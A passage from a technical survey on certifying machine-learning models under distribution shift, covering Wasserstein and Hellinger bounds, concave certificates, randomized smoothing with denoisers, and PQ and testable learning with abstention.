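This is weak duality again, with γ as the multiplier, so every γ gives a valid bound. Sinha and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal at the best γ for any continuous loss, convex or not. Duality thus replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with one maximization per example.

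Each of these maximizations can still be non-convex. But suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most S per unit of distance. In one dimension, its second derivative is then at most S, and subtracting (γ/2)(z − z₀)² lowers that derivative by γ. If γ ≥ S, the result is concave, so gradient ascent finds its global maximum.

The loss ℓ(z) = sin²z has S = 2. If all the data are at z = 0 and γ = 2, the maximum φ is 0 and the bound is 2ρ. If every example then moves to z = 0.95, the transport cost is 0.45 and the loss rises to 0.66, below the bound of 0.90.

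The smaller penalty γ = 1 gives φ = 0.21, and the bound 0.45 + 0.21 = 0.66 is exact. But the function to maximize now has a dip at 0 and a peak on each side. Its gradient is zero at the data point, so gradient ascent started there does not move and returns φ = 0. The computed bound would then be 0.45, below the actual loss. A penalty large enough to make the maximization reliable gives a valid bound at any radius, but the bound grows with the radius at rate γ, so it is useful only for small shifts.

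Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner maximization is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which are not smooth. They instead use ELU units, whose slope changes gradually. Their training procedure moves each example to its approximate maximizer before every update and takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. On MNIST, it kept test accuracy at 99% or more. It matched or outperformed the other adversarial training methods against small attacks but did worse against large ones. The penalty made the inner problem concave for 98% of the training examples. For the other 2%, the search is not guaranteed to have found the maximum.

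The full certificate for the true distribution also contains a sampling term that grows with the number of parameters. Sinha and colleagues omit this term when they plot their certificates, and they concede that it may make the bounds too large for security-critical use. Applying the dual to a set of test examples avoids the term, but the resulting certificate covers only shifts from that sample.

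### Labels need their own assumption

Sinha and colleagues mostly set the transport cost of changing a label to infinity, so an example keeps its label when its input moves. This is reasonable when fog blurs a photograph of a pedestrian, since the photograph still shows a pedestrian. But it doesn't suit every covariate shift. If a patient population gets older, for example, the older patients don't have the same diagnoses as the younger patients they replace.

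Suppose the correct label is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, and a model always predicts 0, so its slope is 0. If all the inputs move from −0.05 to 0.05, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs is 0.1. The formula then allows the error to increase by at most 0.1 × 0 = 0, but the error rises from 0 to 1. This is a covariate shift because the labelling rule stays the same.

Gokavarapu and colleagues overlook this case in their Lemma 3.8, which gives the bound R(f, P) + ρL for covariate shift, where L depends only on the loss and the model. The proof compares the expected loss at two inputs x and x′ but uses the label probabilities at x for both, so the lemma needs a further condition on how fast those probabilities change with the input. Their example of a flipped risk doesn't expose the gap, because it changes the labelling rule and so violates the covariate shift assumption.

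The repair is short. Assume that the label probabilities change by at most K, in total variation, per unit of distance between inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss then has a slope of at most L + K, and

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ρ(L + K).

In the example, K is infinite because the label jumps at 0. If the chance of label 1 instead rose steadily from 0 at −0.05 to 1 at 0.05, K would be 10, and the bound would allow an increase of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which equals the actual increase. Unlike L, K is a property of the data, so it can't be determined by analyzing the network's weights.

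The distance can also include label changes. Chu measures the distance between examples as the distance between the inputs plus κ times the difference between the labels. With κ = 1, the shift in the example has distance 1.1 instead of 0.1, and the joint slope of the loss is 1. The bound now holds, but it is vacuous. An infinite κ restores the rule that each example keeps its label when its input moves, which puts this shift outside every ball.

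### Treating the model as a black box

Slopes are unnecessary if one measures shift by how much the probabilities of outcomes change, ignoring how far apart the outcomes are. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H. For outcomes with probabilities p under P and q under Q,

H² = ½ Σ(√p − √q)² = 1 − Σ√(pq).

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

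For an error rate, the bound follows from a little geometry. Group all the outcomes into two, "the model is wrong" and "the model is right". Grouping can only increase the overlap Σ√(pq), so if the model's error rate is e under P and e′ under Q, then

√(e·e′) + √((1 − e)(1 − e′)) ≥ 1 − ρ².

Now write e = sin²a, e′ = sin²b and 1 − ρ² = cos t. The inequality becomes cos(b − a) ≥ cos t, so b is at most a + t and

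e′ ≤ sin²(a + t),

as long as a + t is no more than a right angle. This equals the formula that Weber and colleagues derive by a more general route, adapted from quantum chemistry. Their method handles any bounded loss and needs only its largest possible value, its mean and its variance on P.

The table applies the bound to a model with a 4% error rate. For scale, the middle column shows how far the frequencies of two equally common classes could move within each radius if nothing else changed.

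| Hellinger radius | Class frequencies, from 50/50 | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64/36 | 11.3% |
| 0.2 | 77/23 | 21.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.6/0.4 | 63.7% |

The method works on large models because it does not depend on the network's size or architecture. Weber and colleagues computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for the language models BERT and DeBERTa on text classification. Each certificate holds with 99% probability over the choice of sample.

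The bounds were tested against 100,000 random changes in class frequencies on CIFAR-10 and on Yelp reviews. The measured errors fell well within the bounds, partly because random changes rarely hit the worst case and partly because the bounds also cover shifts other than changes in class frequencies.

The bound was much tighter on a version of MNIST in which color reveals the label. In the training set, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red. The test set swaps the colors, so a classifier that relies on color fails. If a fraction s of the data has swapped colors, the classifier's error rate is s, which is exactly the value the formula gives.

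Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, including one from Sinha and colleagues. They used small networks and Gaussian data shifted by a fixed vector. The Wasserstein bounds loosened as the networks got wider or deeper, and Sinha and colleagues' bound soon became vacuous as the shift grew. The Hellinger bound hardly depended on the architecture.

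That comparison used a simple synthetic distribution. For images, the Hellinger distance can be a poor measure of small changes, because slight shifts in many pixels add up. Suppose 784 pixel values vary independently, each with a normal distribution, and a new camera raises every pixel by a tenth of its standard deviation. The old and new distributions then barely overlap. Their Hellinger distance is 0.79, and for a model with a 4% error rate on the old images, the bound on the error rate for the new ones is 97%.

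Knowing more about the shift can make the bound much tighter. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues) splits the data into groups by label and by a sensitive attribute such as sex. If only the proportions of the groups change, finding the worst case is a small convex problem. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 2% and 6%, for an overall error of 4%. Within a Hellinger radius of 0.1, the second group can grow to 64% of the population, which raises the overall error to 4.6%. The general bound for the same radius is 11.3%.

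Kang and colleagues use this to certify fairness by bounding a model's loss over nearby distributions in which each label is equally common across sensitive groups. If the training data are so skewed that no such distribution lies within the radius, there is nothing to certify. On six real datasets, their bounds were tight when only the group proportions changed, and looser but still informative when the distribution within each group could also change.

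### Replacing the straight line with a curve

The bound ρL allows for a loss that keeps rising at its steepest slope over any distance. Chu's concave certificates instead use the actual growth of the loss. Let Δ(t) be the largest rise in loss when any one data point moves a distance of at most t. The risk can rise by more than Δ(ρ), because a shift can leave most examples unchanged and move a few of them far.

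Suppose the loss is 0 within a distance of 1 from every data point and can jump to 1 beyond that. Then Δ(0.05) = 0, yet moving 5% of the examples by 1 raises the risk to 5%. The right bound uses the least concave majorant C of Δ, which is the lowest curve that stays on or above Δ and never bends upward. For a plan that moves examples by distances t with an average of at most ρ,

average of Δ(t) ≤ average of C(t) ≤ C(average of t) ≤ C(ρ).

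The middle step applies Jensen's inequality for concave functions. In the example, C(t) = t up to a distance of 1, so the bound is 5%, which is exact. The Lipschitz bound is infinite because of the jump.

Certificates for single inputs also give a bound on the average error after a shift, provided that each input keeps its label when it moves. If a verifier has certified a correct answer within distance r for all but a fraction u of the examples, and the examples move by at most ρ on average, then the error after the shift is at most u + ρ/r, because at most a fraction ρ/r of the examples can move farther than r. This result does not require a global bound on the slope. For example, if 90% of the examples are certified at r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, the error is at most 10% + 10% = 20%.

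Computing Δ exactly is usually impossible for a deep network, so Chu bounds the growth of each layer with a concave curve and composes the curves. The improvement over the Lipschitz bound comes from layers whose output levels off. For example, a normalization layer, which rescales its input to a standard size, has a very steep slope near zero but a bounded output. For a layer with 100 inputs and a typical stabilizing constant of 0.00001, an input change of 1 can change the output by up to 316 under the Lipschitz bound, but only 20 under Chu's curve. For linear layers, ReLUs and the usual cross-entropy loss, the curve is the same straight line as the Lipschitz bound. The layer-by-layer method therefore doesn't improve the bound for an ordinary ReLU network with a product of norms of 64.

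In Chu's small test of the certificates, a network with two layers of 16 tanh units learned to predict travel times to the center of Madrid from 1,000 map positions. For radii up to 0.001, the new bound was always below the Lipschitz bound. A third method, which multiplies the radius by the average gradient at the data, sometimes gave lower numbers, but it is only an approximation for very small shifts and can underestimate the true risk.

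### Loss on the distribution that actually arrives

A worst-case bound covers every distribution in the ball, but a deployed model's data come from only one of them. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare training methods by their loss on that target distribution, Q. For ordinary training, their result implies that the loss on Q is at most the best achievable loss on P, plus L·W(P, Q), plus a sampling error. They also give an example in which the term L·W(P, Q) can't be improved.

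With DRO training at radius r, the bound's distance term measures only the part of the shift that lies outside the ball, so it disappears once r reaches W(P, Q). The bound also gains a penalty that grows with r, equal to the amount by which the worst-case risk in the ball exceeds the ordinary risk of the best model for P. Earlier bounds only got worse as r grew, so they gave no reason to choose a positive radius.

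Robust satisficing, an alternative to DRO, sets a tolerated loss instead of a radius. It allows a training loss up to ε above the minimum and minimizes k, the rate at which the loss can grow with distance from the training data. The bound on the average loss under Q is the best loss on P plus k·W(P, Q), ε and a sampling error, where k is at most L.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a decision x between 0 and 1 and the loss |1 − xz|, where z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training picks x = 1, which has no loss at z = 1 but a loss of 2 if z moves to 3. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 picks x = 0.4, which has a loss of 0.6 at z = 1 but only 0.2 at z = 3. DRO with any radius below 1 also picks x = 1, so it offers no protection here. Its bound is no better, since the penalty r cancels the reduction in distance from using the ball.

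Li and colleagues find that DRO has the better guarantee when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, because the radius can match the size. They find that robust satisficing has the better guarantee when the direction is known but the shift turns out to be far larger than expected. Without any information about the shift, the training data provide no principled way to set r or ε.

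### Where the radius comes from

The radius can account for two gaps, one between the sample and the distribution P that produced it, and one between P and the future distribution Q.

Theorems on the first gap give a radius at which a ball around N sample points contains P with high probability. For data with d > 2 dimensions, this radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d). *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no method can improve on this rate in general. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions and about 10²³⁶ times as much for a 784-pixel image. Chu calculates N^(−1/d) for a billion samples in 12,288 dimensions, the width of the language model GPT-3, and gets 0.998, which means a billion samples would reduce the radius by 0.2%.

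There are ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. The causal method avoids the dependence on dimension by assuming that the data arise from independent components through a known causal structure. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that the standard radius ignores how difficult the observed dataset is, and suggests fitting the radius to the data by resampling, cross-validation or learning. A fitted radius may work well without guaranteeing that P lies in the ball. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives this warning about radii taken from conformal prediction, which builds sets of likely answers.

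When the goal is only to certify a finished model, the radius doesn't need to include the first gap. The bound depends on the model's average loss on P, a single number, and the error in estimating it from N fresh examples shrinks as 1/√N in any dimension. With 10,000 held-out examples and a loss between 0 and 1, there is at most a 1% chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than 1.5 percentage points. Allowing for this error raises the earlier guarantee from 14% to 15.5%. Li and colleagues also compare average losses instead of whole distributions, so their sampling errors shrink at the same rate.

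The second gap is harder to avoid. If unlabelled inputs from Q are available, one can measure their distance from the training inputs. Gokavarapu and colleagues do this in one dimension by sorting both samples and pairing them in order. For the samples 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, the paired values differ by 0.1 on average. To bound the distance between P and Q, one must add the sampling error of each sample to this distance between the samples, which brings back the rate N^(−1/d).

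The camera example shows how large this error can be. The true Wasserstein distance between the old and new images is 2.8, in units of a pixel's standard deviation. But two independent images from the same camera are typically about 40 apart, and the measured distance between two samples of 1,000 images is more than 35 even if nothing has changed, which hides a shift of 2.8.

Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem. Changes in class frequencies are an exception, since the distance then depends on only one number per class. Otherwise the radius is often a design choice, and the certificate holds only if the shift stays within it. In the first example, the error stays below 14% if the shift is no larger than 0.05, and someone has to judge from knowledge of the application whether the shift will stay within that limit.

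## Certifying a model by adding random noise to its inputs

A bound based on slope is useless when the network is steep, as large networks usually are. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the original classifier f with a smoothed model g. To classify an input x, g adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of x, runs f on them and returns the class with the most votes. Formally, g(x) is the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

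Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class has probability p > 1/2, then g returns the same class for every input within Euclidean distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For noise σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If the runner-up is known to have a low probability q, the radius increases to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is 0.83 for q = 0.02.

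### Why the radius holds

When the input moves by δ, its cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap. Suppose we know only that f assigns 90% of the old cloud to class A. The worst case is the classifier that meets this condition and assigns the least of the new cloud to A. The 10% of the old cloud that it assigns to other classes lies where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For two Gaussians of equal width, that ratio depends only on the position along δ and rises steadily in that direction. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and assigns everything beyond it to another class.

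That boundary lies 1.28σ from x. After the move it is only 1.28σ − ‖δ‖ from the center of the cloud, so class A keeps a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.5 can reduce A's share from 90% to 61%, and a move of 0.64 can reduce it to 50%, where A may lose the vote.

This is a relaxation like those in network verification. It replaces a complicated network with the set of all classifiers that have the same vote share, and the worst case over that set has a simple formula that doesn't depend on the network's size or architecture. Since the flat-boundary classifier belongs to the set, no method that uses only the vote share can certify a larger radius, even though a real network may be stable over a much larger one.

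### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count the candidate's votes.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, put it into the formula and return the class with its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

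The second step needs fresh copies because the class that gets the most votes in a sample tends to have a higher vote share there than its true probability. If the candidate gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes, the confidence limit is 0.890 and the radius is 0.61 instead of 0.64.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if the model gives every noisy copy the same label, 10,000 samples can't certify a radius above 3.2σ, and 100,000 samples raise this limit only to 3.8σ. Large radii therefore require strong noise, which makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed models of 2019 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly with σ = 0.25 but only 44% with σ = 1.

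### Denoisers and the ImageNet record

At radius 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet images. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so a change of size 1.0 could move one value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 3% of the range each. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defense that worked on full-size ImageNet images.

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy copies because it wasn't trained on such images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem allows any f, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f. Diffusion models are well suited to this, since they generate images by removing noise step by step. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an existing diffusion model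 with an existing classifier, without retraining either, and reached 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous record.

Denoising introduces its own distribution shift, because the denoised images differ slightly from real ones. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise whose removal most misleads the classifier, then train the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train a single network to give noisy and clean versions of an image similar internal representations, so it needs no separate denoiser.

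The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent:

| Method | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 500 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 79 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 100 |

The 64% in the last row was measured on only 100 test images, so its margin of error is about 9 points. Each entry uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single model achieves all the results in a row.

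Deterministic certificates have also improved but remain well behind randomized smoothing on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a two-billion-parameter network whose slope is at most 1 by design, and reports 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The certificate takes one run of the network and has no chance of failure from sampling.

### Costs and limits

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) notes that at this rate, the 50,000 images of the usual test set take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card. Diffusion denoisers can take even longer. On a newer card, Lei and colleagues measured about 4 to 52 minutes per image for earlier diffusion methods, even with only 10,000 samples. Their own most accurate model took 1 minute 41 seconds per image with 100,000 samples.

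Several papers from 2026 try to reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speedup from treating the network as linear near the input and calculating the effect of the noise. Real networks are not linear, so whether such a shortcut is sound depends on controlling the approximation error.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, weaken the guarantee to reduce computation. They replace the certificate with a test on one noisy copy of the input, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on sample data so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs both pass the test and have a prediction that an attacker has changed. On ImageNet at the small radius of 0.14, 56% of images passed the test, compared with 70% for full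 smoothing. The method ran the network 51 times per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those runs were used to choose the class. But the guarantee is an average over inputs, so it doesn't protect any particular input, and the errors could all fall on one class or group.

All these guarantees apply only to the smoothed model g, so someone who certifies g but deploys f to save compute has no certificate for the deployed model. But prediction needs fewer samples than certification. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' model took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make abstentions much more common by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

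The Euclidean ball is also a poor fit for some attacks, such as those that change every input value slightly. An ImageNet image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and changing each by t moves the image a Euclidean distance of √150,528·t, or about 388t. A radius of 1.0 covers a uniform change of only 1/388 per value, less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Covering the 8/255 that verifiers often use would take a radius of about 12. For a fixed Euclidean radius, the allowed change per value shrinks as 1/√d in d dimensions. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise, because neighboring pixels carry similar information and noise averages out across them. This permits a larger σ, which partly offsets the shrinkage.

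A different type of noise may work better when the change to an input is measured differently. For the sum of the absolute changes, the Laplace-bridged paper lists earlier results on CIFAR-10. At radius 1.0, uniform noise certified 59.4% of images, while the better of two methods using Laplace noise certified 38.8%.

### Fitting the noise to the input

Some images remain recognizable under strong noise and others do not, which is a reason to choose σ separately for each input, but doing this carelessly breaks the proof. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains that the original and altered inputs must get the same noise distribution, because the proof compares two distributions of the same shape.

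The certificate can fail if the noise level σ varies with the input, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let f return A for inputs between −1 and 1, and B otherwise. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, f returns A for 95% of noisy inputs, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.84. Now suppose the rule for choosing the noise picks σ = 2 at x = 0.1. Class A's share is then only 38%, so the answer changes to B well within the supposedly certified radius.

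*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that choosing the noise level σ separately for each input is sound if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, a smoothed classifier with its own fixed noise level picks σ from a short list, and its certificate proves that the choice stays the same within some radius R₁. A second smoothed model then classifies the image using the chosen σ and certifies a radius R₂. The final radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂, and the error probabilities of the two certificates are added. Some earlier methods kept σ constant by storing a region around each previous input, which made their results depend on the order of the inputs.

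Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results, in percent of images certified, show what this gains:

| Noise | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen per image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.2σ = 1.6, which explains the zero. The adaptive model is nearly as accurate as the model with weaker noise and still certifies some images at radius 2.0. But in every column, some fixed noise level does better, so a fixed level is the better choice when only one known radius matters. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method took about 60% more time per image than ordinary smoothing.

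### From one input to a whole distribution

The overlap between noise clouds can also limit how much a model's average accuracy falls when the data shift. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use a model that answers from a single noisy copy of each input. Its answer is random, so for each example it has some probability of being right. If the input moves a distance t, the total variation distance between the old and new clouds is

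ψ(t) = erf(t/(2√2·σ)) = 2Φ(t/(2σ)) − 1,

where erf is the error function. By the definition of total variation, the chance of a right answer falls by at most ψ(t).

When inputs move by different distances t, accuracy falls by at most the average of ψ(t). Because ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality applies, as it did for Chu's concave certificates, so accuracy falls by at most ψ(W), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

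For noise of 0.5 and an average shift of 0.25, ψ(0.25) = 2Φ(0.25) − 1 = 0.197. A model that is right 90% of the time on noisy inputs is therefore right at least 70% of the time after the shift. The bound also holds when the shift is uneven. If half the inputs move by 0.5 and the rest do not move, accuracy falls by at most half of ψ(0.5), or 19.1 percentage points, which is within the bound of 19.7.

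This gives a Wasserstein certificate without analyzing the weights, because ψ never rises faster than 0.4/σ, or 0.8 here. At the radius of 0.05 from the earlier three-layer example, accuracy falls by at most 4 points, whereas the product of the layer norms gave a vacuous bound. However, the model must work on noisy inputs, and the certificate requires each example to keep its label when its input moves.

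Certifying average accuracy over a distribution takes much less computation than certifying each image separately. Kumar and colleagues needed about 25 seconds and 100,000 samples to certify a model's accuracy over the whole CIFAR-10 distribution, while Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image. However, the distribution-wide certificate covers only average accuracy, so any single prediction may still change. It holds even if an attacker leaves difficult images alone and makes larger changes to vulnerable ones, as long as the average change stays within W.

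### Colors, brightness and rotations

Pixel distance is a poor measure of changes such as lighting, so Kumar and colleagues add noise to the settings of a transformation instead of to the pixels. Their color shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2^θ₁, 2^θ₂ and 2^θ₃, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The size of a shift is the length of the vector θ = (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃). The proof requires that a shift by θ followed by a shift by θ′ equal a single shift by θ + θ′. The noisy versions of a shifted image then have the same distribution of settings as those of the original, but moved by θ, so the overlap formula applies.

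They tested this on CIFAR-10. For brightness and saturation, they used uniform noise over a range of width a, so a shift of size W lowers accuracy by at most W/a, or 10 percentage points when the shift is one tenth as large as the range. For hue, they used noise whose distribution stays the same under any rotation of the color wheel, so the certified accuracy doesn't fall however large the shift is. For color shifts, they kept one randomly chosen color channel and rescaled it, which cancels whatever factor the shift applied to it. They certified 87.1% accuracy for color shifts of any size. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the accuracy they measured for an unprotected model.

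Rotating a digital image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30, because rotated pixels fall between the points of the pixel grid and the software has to interpolate. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), a framework from 2021, handles this by rotating the image to many closely spaced angles and adding ordinary pixel noise to each rotated image. It then bounds the pixel distance between the image at any angle in between and the nearest sampled image. If that distance is at most 0.3, and the smoothed model gives the same answer at every sampled angle with a certified radius above 0.3, the certificate covers the whole range of rotations. Spacing the angles more closely reduces the required radius but means certifying more images.

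Both approaches need a formula for the transformation. Kumar and colleagues say their predefined distances may not capture shifts in weather patterns, user preferences or facial expressions.

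## Using unlabelled test data to accept, reject or abstain

A distance certificate needs a radius, which someone usually has to guess. But the inputs a model will face are often already available, just without labels. A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic model has plenty of its own scans, but paying experts to label them is slow and expensive. It can use the unlabelled scans to check whether this shift threatens this model.

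### A bound with one unobservable term

Let P be the training distribution, Q the test distribution and F a class of classifiers with two possible answers, such as all linear classifiers. Domain adaptation, the study of learning on P for use on Q, has a classical bound with three terms. In the version given by Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, every classifier h satisfies

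err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + disc(h) + λ.

The discrepancy disc(h) is the most that h's rate of disagreement with any classifier f in F can rise between P and Q:

disc(h) = max over f in F of [Pr_Q(h ≠ f) − Pr_P(h ≠ f)].

The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that a single classifier in F can achieve:

λ = min over f in F of [err_P(f) + err_Q(f)].

To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. On Q, h is wrong only where f* is wrong or the two disagree, so err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(f*) + Pr_Q(h ≠ f*). Going from Q to P changes the disagreement by at most disc(h). On P, the two disagree only where one of them is wrong, so Pr_P(h ≠ f*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(f*). Combining these inequalities gives the three terms of the bound.

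The discrepancy depends only on inputs, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. The number of samples needed grows with the VC dimension of F, the largest number of points that F can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is one more than the number of input features, so estimating the discrepancy requires far fewer samples than estimating the Wasserstein distance, for which the sample size grows exponentially with that number.

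Unlabelled data cannot reveal λ, because concept shift can change the labels without changing the input distribution. If P and Q have the same input distribution and some f in F labels both perfectly, then λ is 0. Flipping every test label raises λ to 1 but leaves the unlabelled data the same. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) uses this case to prove that the error guarantee has to grow with λ. Every guarantee below therefore either assumes that λ is zero or includes it in the bound.

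A larger class F makes λ smaller, because more classifiers are available to fit both distributions. But it makes the discrepancy larger, because the maximum runs over more classifiers. The discrepancy can also be intractable to compute, even for simple classes.

### Two ways to refuse

Guarantees become easier to obtain if the learner may decline to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, in which the learner may abstain on individual inputs. It receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and it outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use it. With high probability, two conditions must hold:

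- At most a fraction ε of inputs from Q are in S and misclassified.
- At most a fraction ε of inputs from P are outside S.

The second condition limits abstention on P rather than Q because, if Q has nothing in common with P, abstaining on everything may be the only safe choice. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed a coarser version, testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. Here the learner makes one decision about the whole test set. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

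- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has error at most ε on Q.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, it accepts.

Completeness is a much weaker guarantee for a TDS learner, which may reject a tiny, harmless shift, than for a network verifier. Tolerant versions of TDS learning must also accept whenever P and Q are close in total variation.

Suppose the correct label is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 above it. In the training data, the largest input labelled 0 is 0.4 and the smallest labelled 1 is 0.5. A classifier that switches at 0.45 is then certainly right outside the gap between 0.4 and 0.5. Thresholds that fit the training data disagree inside the gap, so Klivans and colleagues call such a set a disagreement region.

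Let ε be 5%. If 2% of the test inputs fall in the gap, a TDS learner accepts the test set, and its error on that set is at most 2%. If 30% fall in the gap, a TDS learner rejects the whole set, while a PQ learner classifies the other 70% and abstains on the 30%. The classifier may be correct even when the learner rejects or abstains. If the true threshold is 0.45, for example, it would have labelled every input correctly.

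The learner also satisfies the completeness condition, because a gap that contains no training points likely has low probability under P. A fixed interval with probability 1% would contain none of 1,000 training points only about 0.004% of the time.

The size of the shift doesn't matter here. If the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the test inputs all lie between 0.8 and 0.9, the total variation distance is 0.9, yet the classifier makes no mistakes.

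### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

With thresholds, the gap is easy to see. For other classes, Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, finds the doubtful inputs by search:

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the classifiers in F that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most remaining test inputs.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the test set, abstain wherever they differ and return to step 2.
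4. Otherwise, stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. If the true labelling rule belongs to F and h fits the training data perfectly, then the true rule is one of the candidates in step 2. The maximum disagreement over all candidates therefore bounds h's disagreement with the true rule, and the learner can compute this bound without knowing the true rule. The search stops only when this maximum is at most ε, so h is then wrong on at most a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs.

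For a class with VC dimension 10, and 100,000 examples each for training and testing, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem gives an error of at most 5.9% on the test set with 99% probability. The same limit applies to the abstention rate on fresh inputs from P. The guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the test inputs after seeing h. Such an attacker could find one mistake and repeat it thousands of times, and a method that judges each input separately would miss the repetition. In a small experiment with handwritten lower-case letters, a variant of Rejectron was highly accurate and abstained mostly on such repeated errors or on capital letters mixed into the test set.

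Without shift, a learner's error in this setting falls roughly as v/n, where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. With arbitrary shift, the sum of the error and abstention rates falls only as √(v/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. They also warn against using PQ learning to compensate for an unrepresentative training set, because the abstentions could mainly affect one group of people.

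### Moments and sandwiching polynomials

Step 2 of Rejectron is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. Efficient methods avoid this search by assuming something about the training inputs, for example that they follow a Gaussian distribution. They then check whether the test inputs have similar moments, which are averages of products of coordinates such as x₁² or x₁x₂.

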